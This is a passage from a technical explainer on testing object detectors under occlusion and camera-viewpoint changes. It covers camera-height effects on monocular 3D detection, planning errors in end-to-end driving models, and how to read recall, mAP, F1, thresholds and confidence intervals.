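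Cho and colleagues made their test images this way from nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded with six cameras. They inspected the 150 test sequences by eye and excluded four for poor quality. Each sequence took more than eight hours of computing time, and the whole set took over three weeks.

Testers usually have no photograph from the new position to compare with the synthesised view. As a partial substitute, *ArbiViewGen* (2025), which generates new views with a diffusion model, colours the points recorded by the car's laser scanner using the original camera images, then projects them into the new view. Because the points are sparse, comparing the view with them can reveal a misplaced car but may not reveal an error in something as thin as a signpost. For a detector test, the tester should also synthesise the original view and compare recall on it with recall on the real image.

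### A camera 0.76 metres higher

Kumar and colleagues studied detectors that estimate 3D boxes from a single camera image. They trained the detectors on 25,000 simulated CARLA images taken from the height of a car's camera. They then tested them on 5,000 images of another town, taken from between 0.70 metres below and 0.76 metres above the training height, a range that covers small robots, cars and lorries. The table gives the results for a detector called GUP Net. The IoU here compares the volumes of 3D boxes, and a negative depth error means the detector placed objects closer than they were.

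| Change in camera height | Average precision at IoU 0.5 | Average precision at IoU 0.7 | Mean depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.70 m | 41.7 | 9.5 | +0.53 m |
| None | 76.5 | 53.8 | +0.03 m |
| +0.76 m | 41.0 | 7.2 | −0.63 m |

Raising the camera by 0.76 metres lowered GUP Net's score by 35 points at an IoU of 0.5 and by almost 47 points at 0.7. The score of another detector, DEVIANT, fell by about 32 and 44 points. A copy of GUP Net trained at the higher position scored 84.0 and 62.3, so the new views were not harder in themselves. Kumar and colleagues suggest that fewer objects may be hidden from a higher camera, but they have no explanation for a similar improvement at the lower position.

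To find the cause, the researchers replaced parts of GUP Net's predictions with the true values. With the camera 0.76 metres higher, correcting only the depth raised average precision at an IoU of 0.5 from 41.0 to 76.2. Correcting only the objects' size barely changed it, so most of the loss came from boxes at the wrong distance. Correcting every part of the boxes gave a score of 82.3, compared with 85.2 at the original height. This procedure does not add objects that GUP Net missed, so the small difference suggests that the detector still found nearly all the same objects. A test that checked only 2D boxes could therefore show a much smaller effect for the same camera change.

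A mean depth error of 0.63 metres can cause such a large loss because the 0.7 requirement allows little depth error. For a car 4.5 metres long that faces the camera, a box misplaced by 0.79 metres in depth fails the requirement even if the rest of the box is perfect. For a broadside car 1.8 metres wide, the limit is 0.32 metres. The mean also understates the size of individual errors, because boxes placed too far away partly cancel those placed too close.

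### Estimating depth from the road

One way to estimate an object's distance from a single image is to find where it touches the road. On a flat road, with a level camera,

depth = focal length × camera height / pixels below the horizon

Suppose a detector has learned this relationship from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, mounted 1.5 metres above the road. An engineer then raises the camera by 0.76 metres, to 2.26 metres. A point on the road 30 metres away now appears about 75.3 pixels below the horizon (1,000 × 2.26/30). If the detector still uses a height of 1.5 metres, it calculates a depth of about 20 metres (1,000 × 1.5/75.3). It would make the same proportional error at every distance, so it would place a car 60 metres away at about 40 metres.

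Pitch can cause even larger errors. From the original height of 1.5 metres, the point at 30 metres appears 50 pixels below the horizon. If the camera tilts up by 5° and the detector doesn't correct for it, the point moves to about 138 pixels below the assumed horizon, and the formula gives a depth of 11 metres. If the camera tilts down by 5°, the point appears above the assumed horizon, and the formula gives no usable depth.

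Kumar and colleagues' analysis assumes a simple detector whose depth estimate decreases linearly as an object's centre moves down the image. Raising the camera moves the object down the image, so the estimate becomes too small, and lowering the camera makes it too large. The measured errors have the same signs.

The road formula predicts an error of about 10 metres for an object 30 metres away, but GUP Net's mean error over objects at all distances was 0.63 metres. GUP Net probably relies much more on object height than on the road. According to *Object-Scene-Camera Decomposition and Recomposition for Data Efficient Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Kuang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), it calculates depth by comparing an object's height in the image with its estimated real height. A car 1.5 metres tall and 30 metres away is 50 pixels tall in the image whether the camera is at 1.5 or 2.26 metres.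 The 20-metre result therefore applies only to a detector that calculates depth from just the road and an outdated camera height.

### Averaging two depth estimates

CHARM3R, the remedy proposed by Kumar and colleagues, averages the detector's usual depth estimate with one based on the road. To get the road-based depth, it estimates where the bottom of the object appears in the image and applies the road formula with the camera's new height.

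This works because the two estimates err in opposite directions. With the camera 0.76 metres higher, the usual estimate was 0.63 metres too short on average, and a version that used only the road was 0.55 metres too long. CHARM3R's mean error was within a few centimetres of zero.

The mathematical explanation for the road estimate's error is less convincing. With the correct height and image position, the formula gives the right depth of 30 metres (1,000 × 2.26/75.3). Kumar and colleagues derive an error by treating the object's shift in the image as negligible, but in this example the shift adds 25 pixels to an original 50. A more likely cause is that the network, which was trained at only one camera height, places the bottom of the object too close to the horizon when the camera is higher.

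At the higher position, CHARM3R raised GUP Net's average precision from 41.0 to 62.0 at an IoU of 0.5 and from 7.2 to 27.3 at 0.7. This closed about half of the gap to the copy trained at that height at 0.5, and a little over a third at 0.7. At the original height, CHARM3R scored 2 points lower than GUP Net at 0.5 and about 2 points higher at 0.7. Letting the network learn the weights for the two depths worked much worse at the new height (43.1 at an IoU of 0.5), because the learned weights suited the training height.

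Another approach, UniDrive, transforms the new image to resemble one from the original height. The correct shift depends on each object's distance, but the method assumes one distance for everything. With that distance set to 50 metres, it scored 39.3 at the higher position, slightly worse than the unmodified detector. Tuning the distance for the dataset raised the score to 53.1.

Detectors can also learn from more varied camera positions. Kuang and colleagues argue that training images from a fixed camera make 3D detectors sensitive to changes in its pose, because the network learns to estimate depth from a road that always appears at the same angle. They separate training images into objects and backgrounds, recombine them, and render the new scenes from slightly different camera poses. This raised the scores of several detectors on KITTI by a relative 26–48%. KITTI's camera is fixed, though,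 so these gains do not measure robustness to a moved camera.

### From a moved camera to a planned route

End-to-end driving models plan a route from camera images, often detecting objects as an intermediate step. Cho and colleagues tested several of them on nuScenes with the camera pitched by +5° or −10°, raised by 1.0 metre, lowered by 0.7 metres, or moved 1.0 metre along the car's length. They measured how far the planned positions were from the recorded ones over the next three seconds.

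In April 2026, Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues, in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026), added results for World4Drive and their own extension of it, which uses features from a large pretrained depth model. The table gives the average planning error in metres:

| Camera | AD-MLP | DiffusionDrive | VR-Drive | World4Drive | Extended World4Drive |
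|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Pitch +5° | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Pitch −10° | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Height +1.0 m | 0.29 | 1.46 | 0.69 | 1.06 | 0.63 |
| Height −0.7 m | 0.29 | 1.21 | 0.69 | 5.01 | 0.90 |
| Depth +1.0 m | 0.29 | 1.57 | 0.72 | 7.10 | 6.61 |

VR-Drive, Cho and colleagues' own model, was the most robust of the models that depend on images. During training, it renders each scene from random camera positions, and the range of these positions covered the test conditions. Narrowing the range to exclude all five conditions raised the average error in them from 0.68 to 0.82 metres. DiffusionDrive, which trained only on the original viewpoint, averaged 1.17 metres.

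The AD-MLP column shows why planning error is a poor measure of detection. AD-MLP uses only information about the car's own motion and no camera images, yet it has the lowest error in every row. A car that continues much as before will usually stay close to the recorded route, whether or not its software has detected a pedestrian at the kerb. The collision rate is more informative, at 0.19% for AD-MLP and 0.06% for VR-Drive in the original condition.

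A large planning error does not prove that detection failed, either. Hashimoto and colleagues investigated why their model had an error of 6.61 metres when the camera moved 1.0 metre along the car. The model calculates a 3D position for every pixel from its estimated depth and the camera's calibration, then adds this position to the image features. When the researchers kept the images from the moved camera but used the training-time camera position and orientation only in this calculation, the error fell to 0.51 metres, almost the same as with the original camera. Making this change for only the four side cameras reduced the error to 1.30 metres.

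The model planned worse with the correct calibration than with the outdated one. The images therefore contained enough information for a good plan, and the failure came from position values absent from the network's training data. The result also suggests that artefacts in the synthesised images did little harm to this model's planning, although they could still make a small or distant pedestrian harder to detect.

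Cho and colleagues also ran driving models in CARLA, where a bad plan changes what the car encounters next. They used a driving score that combines progress along the route with penalties for mistakes. TCP, an earlier driving model, scored 92.7 with the original camera and 91.1 with the camera 1.0 metre further along the car. With the camera 0.7 metres lower, it scored zero and completed none of the route, but the driving score cannot show whether it missed an object or misjudged the road. VR-Drive averaged 88.3 over the five changed conditions and scored 84.0 in the original one. Its score of 98.4 with the higher camera suggests that chance noticeably affects the results of this test, which uses only a fifth of the routes in an existing benchmark.

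A tester can separate the errors by recording the detector's boxes as well as the final plan. If a car plans a route through a pedestrian and the detector produced no box there, detection failed. If the detector produced a box but placed it 10 metres too far away, the depth estimate failed. If the box is correct, the fault lies in a later step. When the planner takes boxes as input, the tester can also rerun the scene with the true boxes. If the error disappears, it came from detection or localization; otherwise, it came from planning.

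## How should the scores from these tests be read?

The most direct score for both kinds of test is recall at a stated detection threshold, counting only boxes that match the intended target. To judge a difference between two scores, the reader also needs to know how many targets the tester used and whether they were the same in both conditions.

### What each score leaves out

A detector can raise its recall by reporting far more objects than are present, because boxes that match no target don't lower recall. SSD found many heavily occluded pedestrians this way, with roughly 100 times as many false positives as Faster R-CNN.

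mAP takes false positives into account, but it depends only on the order of the scores and not on their size. Suppose bad light halves the score of every box in a test set. The order stays the same and so does mAP, but a detection threshold of 0.5 now removes practically every box. For this reason, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, argue for evaluating the boxes that remain after thresholding.

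Some false positives do not affect mAP. In the example with four pedestrians, the lowest-scoring correct box had a score of 0.40, and average precision was 0.69. Adding a hundred false boxes with scores below 0.40 would not change average precision, because recall no longer rises in that range. *Probabilistic Object Detection* also describes cases where mAP obscures false detections.

F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for misses,

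F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Misses and false positives carry the same weight in the denominator, which suits some tasks better than others. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) compared detectors on 1,511 apples at a threshold of 0.05. The counts for two of them give these scores:

| Detector | Found | Missed | False positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
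| YOLOv10n | 1,445 | 66 | 745 | 0.78 |
| YOLO11n | 1,465 | 46 | 920 | 0.75 |

In the apple-detection comparison, YOLOv10n had the highest F1, but YOLO11n missed 30% fewer apples and did best on strict localization. If the task were detecting pedestrians, most engineers would probably prefer YOLO11n.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, make this preference explicit with a number λ, the false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss:

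cost = λ × misses + false positives

YOLO11n avoids 20 misses but produces 175 extra false positives, so it has the lower total penalty whenever λ is above 8.75. λ also determines which boxes to keep. If a box has probability p of surrounding a real object, the average penalty is λp for discarding it and 1 − p for keeping it, so the system should keep the box when p is at least 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 9, the system should keep every box with at least a 10% chance of being real. Raw confidence scores are often poor estimates of this probability, so Taylor and colleagues train a second model to calculate it.

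Mean confidence is misleading if the tester averages only the boxes above the threshold. Suppose a detector scores two pedestrians at 0.90 and 0.52, which average 0.71. Occlusion lowers the scores to 0.85 and 0.45, and a threshold of 0.5 removes the second box. The mean rises to 0.85, although the detector now misses one of the two pedestrians.

### How a gradual decline becomes a sudden loss

Suppose a detector gives five pedestrians scores of 0.70, 0.68, 0.66, 0.64 and 0.62 when they are fully visible. Each score falls by 0.05 with every 20-percentage-point increase in occlusion, and all the boxes stay in the right place. The software keeps boxes that score at or above the threshold.

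| Occlusion level | Mean confidence | Recall at a threshold of 0.6 | Recall at 0.5 | Recall at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.66 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 0.61 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 0.56 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 80% | 0.46 | 0% | 20% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.5, recall stays at 100% up to 40% occlusion and then drops by 40 points at each step, even though the scores decline at a constant rate. At 0.6, the same drop begins at 20% occlusion, and at 0.4 it does not occur. The drop is steep because the five scores are close together. If they were more spread out, they would cross the threshold one after another, and recall would fall more gradually.

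A bend in a recall curve does not prove that the network suddenly failed at that occlusion level, because the bend also depends on the detection threshold. In the occlusion benchmark on Hugging Face, YOLOv8m's recall fell fastest between 60% and 80% occlusion, but without knowing the detection threshold, a reader cannot tell where the fall would begin in a car. Testers can also report recall at a threshold close to zero, to distinguish objects detected with low scores from those whose boxes are missing or misplaced.

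Taylor and colleagues used clear-day driving images from BDD100K to set a threshold for YOLOv8x that kept the average share of missed objects within 20%. With the same threshold, the detector missed 28–36% at night. Lower thresholds brought the night-time misses back within 20% but produced 43 to 117 false positives per image, which would make the output almost useless to a car. On DAWN, a set of traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, using a separate threshold for each kind of weather kept misses within 20% with only 1.6 to 6.2 false positives per image.

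The right threshold can also differ between copies of the same detector. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained 11 copies of each of four pedestrian detectors, all built on networks from 2022 or earlier. For each copy, they looked for the highest threshold at which it missed the fewest nearby, unobstructed pedestrians. It varied greatly even among copies of the same design, so a threshold chosen for one copy may not suit another.

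A fixed threshold can make a failure look worse than it is. To check for this in *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) calculated mAP as well as recall for three detectors on aerial search-and-rescue images. They chose each threshold on clean images and left it unchanged. In simulated dim light, all three detectors had a recall of zero. Their mAP also collapsed, so a lower threshold would not have helped.

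### Precision when the tester labels only one target

A detector reports everything it recognizes, but a single-target test counts only one object as correct. If an image contains the target pedestrian, two parked cars and a cyclist, a perfect detector outputs four boxes. One matches the target and the other three count as false positives, so precision is 25%.

This may explain why YOLOv8m had a precision of only 23% on the unoccluded images of the Hugging Face benchmark. It output 7,167 boxes for 2,000 targets, and 1,625 of the boxes matched a target. Each target can match only one box, so precision could not have exceeded 28% (2,000/7,167) even if the detector had found every target. Nearly all of the shortfall therefore comes from the extra boxes.

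The published counts don't show how many of the 5,542 unmatched boxes surrounded real objects. The truncation control is some evidence that many did. At 40% truncation, recall had dropped, but precision had risen from 30% to 39% because there were far fewer false positives. Truncation could have had this effect by removing neighbouring cars and pedestrians from the image, but it could also have done so by removing background where the detector had falsely detected objects.

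A low detection threshold could also contribute to YOLOv8m's low precision. At a threshold of 0.05, YOLO11n produced 920 false positives for 1,511 apples in a test where only the target class mattered. Detections of other real objects are probably the main cause, but the benchmark does not prove it. The researchers could check by comparing the unmatched boxes with all the labels in the original images.

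Some correct boxes would still count as false positives, because the original labels are incomplete too. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reviewed 600 images each from Pascal VOC, COCO and KITTI and 500 from Cityscapes. Its corrected labels reduced the rate of missing objects by 50% on Pascal VOC and by 72% on KITTI.

Precision also adds little information about occlusion in this benchmark. It fell from 23% to 14% as the occlusion level rose from 0% to 80%, but the number of unmatched boxes rose only from 5,542 to 5,577. The decline comes almost entirely from missed targets, which recall already measures.

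A better way to count false alarms is to use images without any targets. *Decoupled Gradient Harmonized Detector for Partial Annotation* (2020) did this for microscope images in which experts had labelled only some of the diseased cells. It counted the boxes the detector drew on images known to contain no such cells. For a pedestrian test, people could select street images without pedestrians, and the tester could report the number of pedestrian boxes per image.

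### Boxes on the wrong object

High confidence does not show that the detector has found the intended target. In He's July 2026 robot study, the target was visible in 100% of scenes with 3 items in front of it, but in only 12% of scenes with 12 items. Grounding DINO's mean confidence still stayed near 0.40 because its boxes lay on similar items.

The three detectors in the study behaved differently. The table shows the correlation between confidence and the logarithm of the number of visible pixels. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

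| Detector | Mean confidence, 3 items | Mean confidence, 12 items | Correlation with visibility | Confident boxes on the target, 3 items | Confident boxes on the target, 12 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 29% | 0% |
| OWLv2 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 100% | 0% |
| SAM 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 100% | 0% |

Grounding DINO did poorly even with the target in full view, because its best box tended to enclose the whole group of items. OWLv2 and SAM 3 located the visible target reliably, and their confidence fell as it disappeared, but a threshold on that confidence separated hidden targets from visible ones poorly. When He set OWLv2's threshold to keep 95% of the scenes with a visible target, it still reported the target in 95% of the scenes with 12 items. The same rule gave 85% for Grounding DINO and 100% for SAM 3, where the threshold removed nothing because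 most of the scores shared the same minimum value.

Confidence also varied with the kind of object. In a second experiment with nine food items, the cream cheese was never visible from the fixed camera but had a mean confidence of about 0.60, while the ketchup was visible in 88% of its scenes and had a mean of only about 0.39. Lower confidence for cyclists than for pedestrians in a road test therefore does not by itself show that cyclists are harder to see.

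On real video, Grounding DINO's mean confidence fell from 0.73 for fully visible objects to 0.53 in the heavily occluded frames, where nearly all of its boxes missed the tracked object. In the three clips whose occluded frames also contained another object of the same class, it never located the tracked object. In the six clips without such an object, it located the tracked object in 8% of the occluded frames.

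Confidence can also fall when nothing hides the target. In He's ring arrangement, the target kept about 209 visible pixels on average, yet Grounding DINO detected it less often as the ring grew. Clutter caused this drop, but a tester who looked only at confidence would have attributed it to occlusion.

These percentages do not come from driving data and do not apply to pedestrians on a street. Testers can reduce the risk of the same confusion in a street test by labelling every pedestrian in the image and assigning each box to the pedestrian it overlaps most before counting the target as found.

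### How much of a difference could be chance?

A test uses a sample of all possible targets, so another sample would give a slightly different recall. For recall p on n independent targets, the usual 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

YOLOv8m had a recall of 44% on 2,000 targets at 80% occlusion, with an interval of about ±2 points. The smallest occlusion band in the pedestrian benchmark by Gilroy and colleagues has only 55 pedestrians, so a recall of 50% there has an interval of about ±13 points. If recall were 60% in one band of that size and 50% in the next, the 10-point difference would have an interval of about ±18.5 points and could easily be due to chance.

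Sampling error also affects rankings. At 80% occlusion, Deformable DETR found 46.8% of 1,000 targets and YOLOv8m found 43.9% of 2,000. If the two samples were independent, the difference of about 3 percentage points would have a 95% margin of error of nearly ±4 points, so these totals do not show which detector was better at that level of occlusion.

The simple formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a detector finds all 55 pedestrians, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. The Wilson interval, which the apple study uses, runs from about 93% to 100%. A detector that misses one pedestrian in twenty on average could plausibly find all 55.

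Repeated measurements of one target do not count as separate targets. When Onyenweaku and colleagues evaluated their occlusion score, three trained copies of YOLOv8x produced 1,941 detections of 682 pedestrians. They calculated the confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and recalculating the result. They resampled pedestrians instead of detections, because treating the detections as independent would have made the interval too narrow. For consecutive video frames, the tester should resample whole clips, as in He's study.

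These intervals do not include differences between training runs. Feifel and colleagues estimated that variation from their 11 copies of each detector, and the resulting intervals overlapped for some designs. A small difference between two detectors can therefore come from random choices in training, even if the test set is very large.

### Comparing the same target before and after

Comparing the same pedestrian before and after the change removes much of the chance variation. Clothing, lighting and distance affect both images of a pair equally, so they cannot make one condition easier than the other. Here is a possible result for 200 pedestrians before and after a post hides part of them:

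| | Found behind the post | Missed behind the post |
|---|---|---|
| Found in full view | 140 | 20 |
| Missed in full view | 4 | 36 |

Recall fell from 80% (160 of 200) to 72% (144 of 200). If the results came from two separate groups of 200 pedestrians, the interval around the 8-point loss would be about ±8.3 points, which just includes zero. With the same pedestrians in both conditions, the interval narrows to about ±4.7 points.

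McNemar's test uses only the pairs whose result changed. *C2-Faith* (2026) explains it for comparing two models on the same examples, and it works the same way for one detector in two conditions. If the post had no effect, the 24 changes should split about evenly between losses and gains. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) gives the exact version, which treats each change as a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would then have a probability of about 0.0015, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

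Authors should publish all four counts, because readers cannot run this test from the two recall figures alone. If the tester keeps only the 160 pedestrians found in full view, the detector loses 20 of them under occlusion, or 12.5%. If all 200 are included, the four gains partly offset those losses, and the number found falls from 160 to 144, a net loss of 10%. A sweep that starts only with detected targets can record losses but no gains, so it slightly overstates the effect of any change, including a harmless one. Running the control condition on the same pedestrians shows how many the detector would lose without occlusion.

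Comparing detections on the same image before and after a change also separates missed people from misplaced boxes. Vinaykumar and Kamasani compared the two predicted boxes for each person detected both times. The boxes mostly stayed on the person, so the main failure was lost detections. An operator may notice a misplaced box, but when the detector returns no boxes, its output is the same whether the image contains nobody or a person it missed.

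### Average, worst-case and exposure-weighted scores

A test with several occlusion levels or viewpoints produces several recall figures, and the way a tester combines them can change the result considerably. On KITTI, YOLOv8x found 97% of the fully visible pedestrians, 90% of the partly occluded and 73% of the largely occluded. In the KITTI sample that Gilroy and colleagues used, the corresponding groups made up about 79%, 11% and 10% of the pedestrians. These shares can stand in for how often a car meets each group:

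| Score | Calculation | Recall | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (97 + 90 + 73)/3 | 87% | How well does the detector do if every level counts equally? |
| Worst case | Lowest of the three | 73% | How badly does it do at the hardest level tested? |
| Exposure-weighted | 0.79 × 97 + 0.11 × 90 + 0.10 × 73 | 94% | What share of the pedestrians on such streets would it find? |

The average is useful for comparing detectors on the same test, but it changes if the tester adds another difficult level. The exposure-weighted score changes with the route, and would fall to about 88% on a street lined with parked cars, where the shares might be 40%, 30% and 30%. A real exposure-weighted score would require counting how often each level occurs where the car will drive. The number of labelled pedestrians at each level in a dataset is only a rough substitute.

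The worst case depends on how finely the tester divides the conditions. The 73% is an average over many pedestrians, and recall could be much lower for those with hidden heads. A search for failing viewpoints divides the conditions more finely, down to the worst individual views. But small groups can make the worst case look worse than it is. If true recall were 50% in each of ten bands of 55 pedestrians, the lowest measured recall would typically be about 40% by chance.

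An average score can hide a complete failure. In one of Vinaykumar and Kamasani's two datasets, simulated rain reduced the three detectors' recall by at most 11%, while the strongest dimming reduced it to zero. The average of these two results would suggest that the detectors find almost half the people in bad conditions, which is wrong for both rain and low light. The detectors did about as badly on 300 real night-time drone images as in the simulated low light, finding 2 of 759 people.

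Even a score without explicit weights depends on the mix of targets in the test set. Feifel and colleagues counted 348 unobstructed pedestrians within about 22 metres of the car in the CityPersons validation images and 1,269 farther away. They found that distant pedestrians dominate the usual "reasonable" group. Their score, the log-average miss rate, is a geometric mean of the miss rates at nine false-positive levels, so lower is better:

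| Detector's feature network | "Reasonable" group | Nearby pedestrians only |
|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 3.8% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 4.7% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 5.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 4.5% |

FPN-ResNet-50 ranked last on the usual group and second on nearby pedestrians. The intervals for nearby pedestrians overlap, so their order is uncertain, but the usual score was clearly a poor guide to how the detectors compared at close range. The nearby group excludes pedestrians who are substantially hidden, such as a person stepping out from behind a van 10 metres ahead.

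## How do occlusion tests differ from viewpoint tests?

An occlusion test hides part of the target's visible surface and leaves the rest of its image unchanged, so the detector has less evidence. A viewpoint test gives the detector different evidence, because surface that was out of sight replaces some of the visible surface, and the rest appears at a new angle or size.

### What happens to the visible surface

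An occluder hides part of the target's surface that the camera would otherwise capture, but every point that remains visible keeps its place and appearance in the image. Moving the camera instead hides some points that were visible, brings others into view, and changes how the points visible from both positions look.

Suppose a car is a box 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, seen from far away at its own height. At an azimuth θ between 0° and 90°, its apparent width is

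1.8 cos θ + 4.5 sin θ

The front contributes the first term and the side contributes the second.

| Azimuth | Apparent width | Share taken up by the front | Share taken up by the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.80 m | 100% | 0% |
| 10° | 2.55 m | 69% | 31% |
| 30° | 3.81 m | 41% | 59% |
| 68° | 4.85 m | 14% | 86% |
| 90° | 4.50 m | 0% | 100% |

When a car seen head-on turns 30°, its whole front is still visible, but it looks narrower and fills less than half of the car's image. At 90°, the front is out of view and a complete side is visible. An occluder that hid the whole front in the head-on view would leave nothing to detect. The two tests therefore cannot share a scale based on how much of the originally visible surface is lost.

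### Ordered levels and unordered angles

Occlusion levels have a natural order as long as the occluder only grows. Every part of the target visible at 60% occlusion is also visible at 40%, so the higher level never adds information about the target. A detector may still find a pedestrian at 60% after missing the same one at 40%. The scale ends at 100%, where no pixel of the target remains and any detection comes from the surroundings or from chance.

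Unlike occlusion levels, viewpoints have no natural order of severity, because the image from one angle rarely contains everything visible from another. Azimuth returns to its starting point after 360°, so a car at 350° looks more like one at 0° than a car at 90° does. Elevation, distance and roll are separate dimensions, and no rule determines whether 20° of elevation is more severe than 40° of azimuth. A larger turn is not always harder to recognize. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) describes research in which networks did worst on objects turned 90° from their usual pose, whichever axis the objects turned about.

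This difference also appears in driving data. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, examined which pedestrians in nuScenes six 3D detectors missed. Three of the detectors used cameras and three used laser scanners. The researchers related each possible cause to the misses with two statistics:

- Kendall's tau measures whether detection consistently rises or falls as a quantity increases. It runs from −1 to 1.
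- Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, whatever the shape of the relationship. It is zero if they are unrelated.

Occlusion had a clear effect on both mutual information and Kendall's tau, especially for the camera detectors. The pedestrian's yaw angle had relatively high mutual information but no comparable trend in tau. For example, if recall were 90% at 0°, 70% at 90° and 90% at 180°, tau would be close to zero even though the angle clearly mattered. The yaw result is weaker evidence for cameras, because the laser-scanner detectors were more sensitive to the shape and orientation of the pedestrian's box.

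A tester can summarise an occlusion sweep with one number, such as the occlusion level at which recall falls below 50%. A viewpoint test needs a map of recall over several angles, and its average depends on which angles the tester includes.

### What a perfect detector would score

In an occlusion test, testers expect recall to decline, because even a perfect detector must fail when an object is completely hidden. They ask how much occlusion it takes for recall to decline. In a viewpoint test, they hope for a constant result, because the detector should still report a pedestrian who is seen from behind.

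That hope is somewhat unfair because some views contain less information than others. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* notes that many difficult images show an object with its long axis pointing at the viewer. Others hide a telltale detail, such as the face of a watch, which makes the object harder for people to recognize too. A tester can check how hard a view is by showing the same images to people.

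The two tests also differ in the true box used for scoring. An occlusion sweep keeps the full-extent box, so it penalises a detector that boxes only the visible part of the target. A viewpoint test redraws the true box to fit the target's outline in each view, so boxing the visible part is not penalised. Part of the drop in score at high occlusion levels may therefore come from the scoring rule. To make the tests more comparable, the tester can score each occluded target against both its full-extent box and a box around its visible part.

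Unfamiliar views and occlusion also have different remedies. More training images can fill the gap left by an unfamiliar view, as they did for the copy of GUP Net trained with the higher camera. For occlusion, training can teach a detector to make better use of a visible head and shoulders, but it cannot recover the parts of a person that a van hides.

### How each test changes other factors

Moving the camera usually changes the occlusion level. Suppose a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall stands 10 metres from the camera and 3 metres behind a wall 1 metre high. From a camera 1.4 metres above the road, the wall hides the lowest 0.83 metres of the pedestrian, or 49%. From 2.8 metres, it hides 0.23 metres, or 13%. If a detector does better from the higher position, the reason could be the new angle or the extra 0.6 metres of the pedestrian now visible.

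Moving the camera sideways has a similar effect. If the pedestrian is behind a lamp post instead of the wall, moving the camera 1 metre to the side shifts the hidden strip by 0.43 metres at the pedestrian's distance. That is almost the width of a pedestrian, so a post that covered the middle of the body may no longer cover any of it.

Each manipulation has side effects that call for a different control condition:

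| Change | Side effects | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Paste an occluder over the target | New edges and a new object in the image | Paste the same occluder beside the target |
| Turn the target | Different size, outline and self-occlusion | Adjust the distance until the target covers the same area |
| Move the camera | Different background, size, self-occlusion and objects in front | Remove the occluders, then turn the target by the same angle in front of a fixed camera |

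The control for a moved camera works because a pedestrian looks nearly the same whether the camera circles them or they turn on the spot. Only the background and lighting differ, so if the detector fails in just one case, the pedestrian's pose is probably not the cause.

In photographs of real traffic, testers have to separate these factors statistically. Onyenweaku and colleagues checked whether distance could explain their occlusion results on KITTI. Using distance alone, they could tell a heavily occluded pedestrian from a fully visible one about 62% of the time. Within narrow distance bands, this fell to between 46% and 59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

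*What is Holding Back Convnets for Detection?* (Pepik, Benenson and colleagues, 2015) found two causes that can lower scores for both occlusion and viewpoint. It measured R-CNN, the forerunner of Faster R-CNN, separately for ranges of azimuth, elevation, size, occlusion and truncation. R-CNN's scores closely followed the number of pixels an object occupied, which is low for small objects, heavily occluded objects and frontal views. A half-hidden car and a car seen head-on could therefore both be hard to detect simply because they cover few pixels. The scores also followed how common each condition was in the training images. R-CNN did well on objects photographed from about their own height, which made up most of the training data, and failed on those seen from directly above or below.

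### When a hidden joint is a matter of viewpoint

Self-occlusion can make a viewpoint effect look like an occlusion effect. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians and compared miss rates when a given joint was visible and when it was hidden. Cascade R-CNN, the detector with the lowest miss rate, missed 5.6% of all pedestrians at a threshold of 0.25. Its miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher when the right knee was hidden. The difference was 5.2 points for the right shoulder and only 2.1 for the left eye.

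The paper concludes that hiding the lower body harms detection more than hiding the upper body or the head. This seems to contradict what Braun and colleagues reported about hidden heads and what Henriksson and colleagues reported about the upper body.

Much of the disagreement may arise because the dataset counts a joint as hidden even if the pedestrian's own body hides it. The eyes are hidden in nearly half of the pedestrians, and about 30% of the pedestrians face away from the camera. Many of the hidden eyes therefore belong to people seen from behind, whose outline may be in full view. Hidden knees are more often blocked by a car or another person, which usually hides the ankles too. The small effect of a hidden eye is weak evidence of what happens when an object covers the whole head.

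The detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than others. A side view hides some joints and changes the person's outline. The paper analyses orientation and hidden joints separately, so its results cannot show how much each effect contributes to the disadvantage. Researchers could separate the two by labelling why each joint is hidden and comparing front and side views in which other objects hide the same body parts.

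### Mapping accuracy onto the object's surface

Both tests change which parts of an object are visible, so a map of its surface can connect them. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, introduced software that makes such maps. The user supplies a 3D model and chooses which properties to vary, such as rotation, zoom or background. The software renders many combinations, runs a vision model on each and records the result. It can also record which point on the object's surface each pixel shows. For every point x on the surface, it can then calculate

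accuracy at x = correct images in which x is visible ÷ all images in which x is visible

The experiments used ResNet-18, a classifier trained on ImageNet, so their results are historical background and do not measure detection. The software can also run object detectors.

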